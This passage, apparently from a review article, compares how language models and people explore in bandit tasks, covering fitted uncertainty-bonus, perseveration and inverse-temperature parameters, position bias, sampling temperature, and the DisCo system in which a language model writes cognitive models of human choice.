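| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 0.109 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.137 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.135 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

The rule includes a perseveration term, so the lack of one can't explain the negative values of φ. In GPT-4o-mini, removing the term lowers φ only from −8.0 to −8.9.

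A model with a negative ρ can still tend to repeat its last choice, because φ also affects whether it stays or switches. If a rival machine is 4 points more uncertain than the last one chosen, DeepSeek-R1's φ gives staying an advantage of 9.8 points and its ρ reduces that by 2.0. This leaves a net advantage of 7.8 points, compared with 1.9 for people.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models failed to explore effectively in a directed way, but the upper-confidence-bound algorithm had a lower φ than the models despite its built-in uncertainty bonus. Like the language models, it chose the apparently best machine most consistently around round 50, as if the averages were fixed. The prompt described the machines only as giving "uncertain rewards over time", so the models may not have accounted for drift. In the two-armed bandit, where the averages were fixed, thinking generally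 raised φ, and o3-mini with high thinking had a higher φ than people. Thinking also reduced the models' losses in the restless bandit, although people still lost the least.

### Rigid choices between two planets

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a simpler task. The prompt cast the model as a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, listed the results of earlier trips, and asked for a single letter. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials under each combination of payoffs and sampling settings. Both planets had gold 25% of the time in one version, while in the other X had it 75% of the time and Y 25%.

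On the first trial, the models almost always chose X. When the planets were equally good, they tended to settle on one. At the strictest sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of games, each model chose the same planet on 80 or more of the 100 trials. Averages across games can hide this tendency. For example, at a moderate setting, DeepSeek chose X on 50% of trials overall, but its rate varied so much between games that it must have chosen mostly X in some and mostly Y in others. When X was better, the three models chose it on 95% to 98% of trials at the strictest settings.

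Wang and colleagues fitted a delta rule with softmax, limiting β to values between 0 and 5. Average learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, and β was almost exactly 5 in nearly every condition. They attribute the high β to deterministic choice and not to the limit, but the limit probably matters when both planets are poor. If a win counts as 1, a planet that yields gold 25% of the time has an estimated value of about 0.25. Against an untried planet with a value of zero, the model with a β of 5 would stay only 78% of the time. To reproduce a 97% rate of staying, β would have to be about 14. A habit of repeating choices could produce the same rate with a much lower β, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding a perseveration term.

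Like a side preference, a preference for the first-named option can look like perseveration. Suppose a language model ignores the payoffs and its own past choices, and picks X, which the prompt names first, 88% of the time. It will make the same choice twice in a row on 79% of trials (0.88² + 0.12²). Fitting a rule with only a repetition term would give a w_ρ of 1.32, even though the model does not perseverate. After a choice of Y, the fitted rule would predict another Y 79% of the time, but the model picks Y only 12% of the time.

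A constant preference for planet X can't explain DeepSeek's games, since some of them settled on Y, but it may have contributed to the first choices. Planet X was always named first, so the models might have preferred its position, its letter or both.

### Fitted β and sampling temperature

Wang and colleagues also varied the models' sampling temperature, which is easy to confuse with the inverse of β. A language model gives a score z to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is also a softmax rule, but T scales the model's scores for tokens, while the fitted β scales option values that the researcher calculates from the payoffs.

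The fitted inverse temperature β and the sampling temperature T are directly related only when the score for "X" exceeds the score for "Y" by k times the difference in learned value. In that case β = k/T, so doubling T halves β. If the score for "X" is instead 20 higher whatever the payoffs, the model chooses X more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of either 1 or 2, and the researcher can't learn from those choices how it responds to value.

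At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. The fitted β can still be low, because it depends on how well the researcher's value estimates predict the choices. If a model alternated between two equally good machines, a rule with no repetition term would give a β near zero, even though the choices were perfectly regular. When a model reasons before answering, the temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, so much of the variation in its choices may come from the reasoning.

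Zhang and colleagues tested low, default and high sampling temperatures on the models without built-in thinking and found no systematic change in the fitted parameters. In Wang and colleagues' study, most values of β stayed at the limit of 5, where any change would be hard to see. The exception was Gemini-2.5 at a sampling temperature of 2 when X was better. Its β fell to 0.93, and it chose X on 65% of trials instead of 98%. Its average number of wins fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of its responses. The extra choices of the worse planet would account for about 16 of the 24 lost wins.

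β has no consistent relation to the human value either. It was lower in language models than in people in the restless bandit. But *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models all chose more consistently than people in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players choose between decks of cards that bring rewards and occasional penalties.

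### Newer models and extended reasoning

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b, alongside 46 people. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the 90% button. Only this final answer counted, so, unlike in a bandit task, players never had to give up reward to gain information.

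Their softmax rule has separate terms for a fixed preference between buttons and for repeating the last press, so a preference for button A isn't mistaken for a habit of repeating. Their β is a memory parameter, not an inverse temperature. On each round, the computer also made up to three buttons unavailable. When the last-pressed button was one of them, the player had to choose from the others, which showed a preference among them.

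People found the odd button in about 61% of games, GPT-5-mini did about as well, and an ideal player would have managed 68%. Extended reasoning mainly helped the language models draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Across eight models, it reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every language model still chose its presses less well than people did. Repetition was strongest in several of the weaker models and tended to fall with extended reasoning, which agrees with the fall in ρ that Zhang and colleagues found in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule has no uncertainty bonus, and the best strategy was to press whichever button was most likely to be the odd one, so the study can't show whether newer models have a higher φ.

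*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) measured preference for uncertainty in a search for promising biochemical candidates. It reports that language models, with and without reasoning, chose low-uncertainty candidates more than any of the statistical methods in the comparison. Reasoning made the models stay closer to candidates already in the prompt. However, candidates that resemble earlier ones are usually also less uncertain, so the models may have been repeating earlier choices rather than avoiding uncertainty.

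Training on bandits does not necessarily produce directed exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models to imitate good choices or rewarded them directly. Both methods improved the models' results, and their skill carried over to games six times as long. The paper attributes the improvement to more sophisticated exploitation.

### Discovering choice rules from human data

Other researchers use neural networks and language models to analyse people's choices. Luo and colleagues trained networks that predicted choices slightly better than a logistic model, but the networks didn't produce a rule that a psychologist could read.

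Testing what a network responds to may not reveal the rule either. In Xie's test, the true rule depended heavily on rewards, but swapping the rewards lowered the typical probability of the learner's choice by only 8% for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and by 37% for one kind of recurrent network.

A more direct approach is to have a language model write the rule. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to write candidate models as short programs. Their system, DisCo, fits each program to the first half of a person's choices and scores it on the second half. It then adds the best programs to the prompt as examples for the next attempt. DisCo rejects programs that use information unavailable at the time of the choice, and prompts the language model to remove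 redundant parameters.

Without these checks, a program can score well for invalid reasons. In a planning task, searches with neither check reached an average BIC of 158, compared with 221 for searches with both (lower is better). Some of the programs accepted without the checks gave different outputs for the same input or used the choice they were supposed to predict.

In the learning task, which was close to a bandit, 386 people chose between three options. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The starting model had a softmax rule with β and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. DisCo's model kept β but used a single learning rate and made the values of unchosen options decay. Five searches from the starting model reached an average BIC of 74.5, compared with 76.1 for the starting model itself. Searches from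 a minimal model did better, averaging 70.6, so the result depends on where the search begins.

The starting model had no φ or ρ, and the changes Kwon and colleagues describe concern learning, so this is not good evidence against either term. But forgetting can produce choices that look like the effect of either one. Suppose A and B both had a value of 0.6 when the person last chose B. Since then, A's value has stayed the same and B's has shrunk by 20% per trial. With a β of 5, the probability of choosing A is 81% after three trials and 94% after ten. A rule without forgetting could explain the 81% with a positive ρ, and the rise to 94% with a negative φ or a slow choice trace.

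Keeping past payoffs on the screen would help separate these explanations. If people then returned to neglected options much more readily, forgetting would be the more likely cause, since a habit or a dislike of uncertainty should remain.
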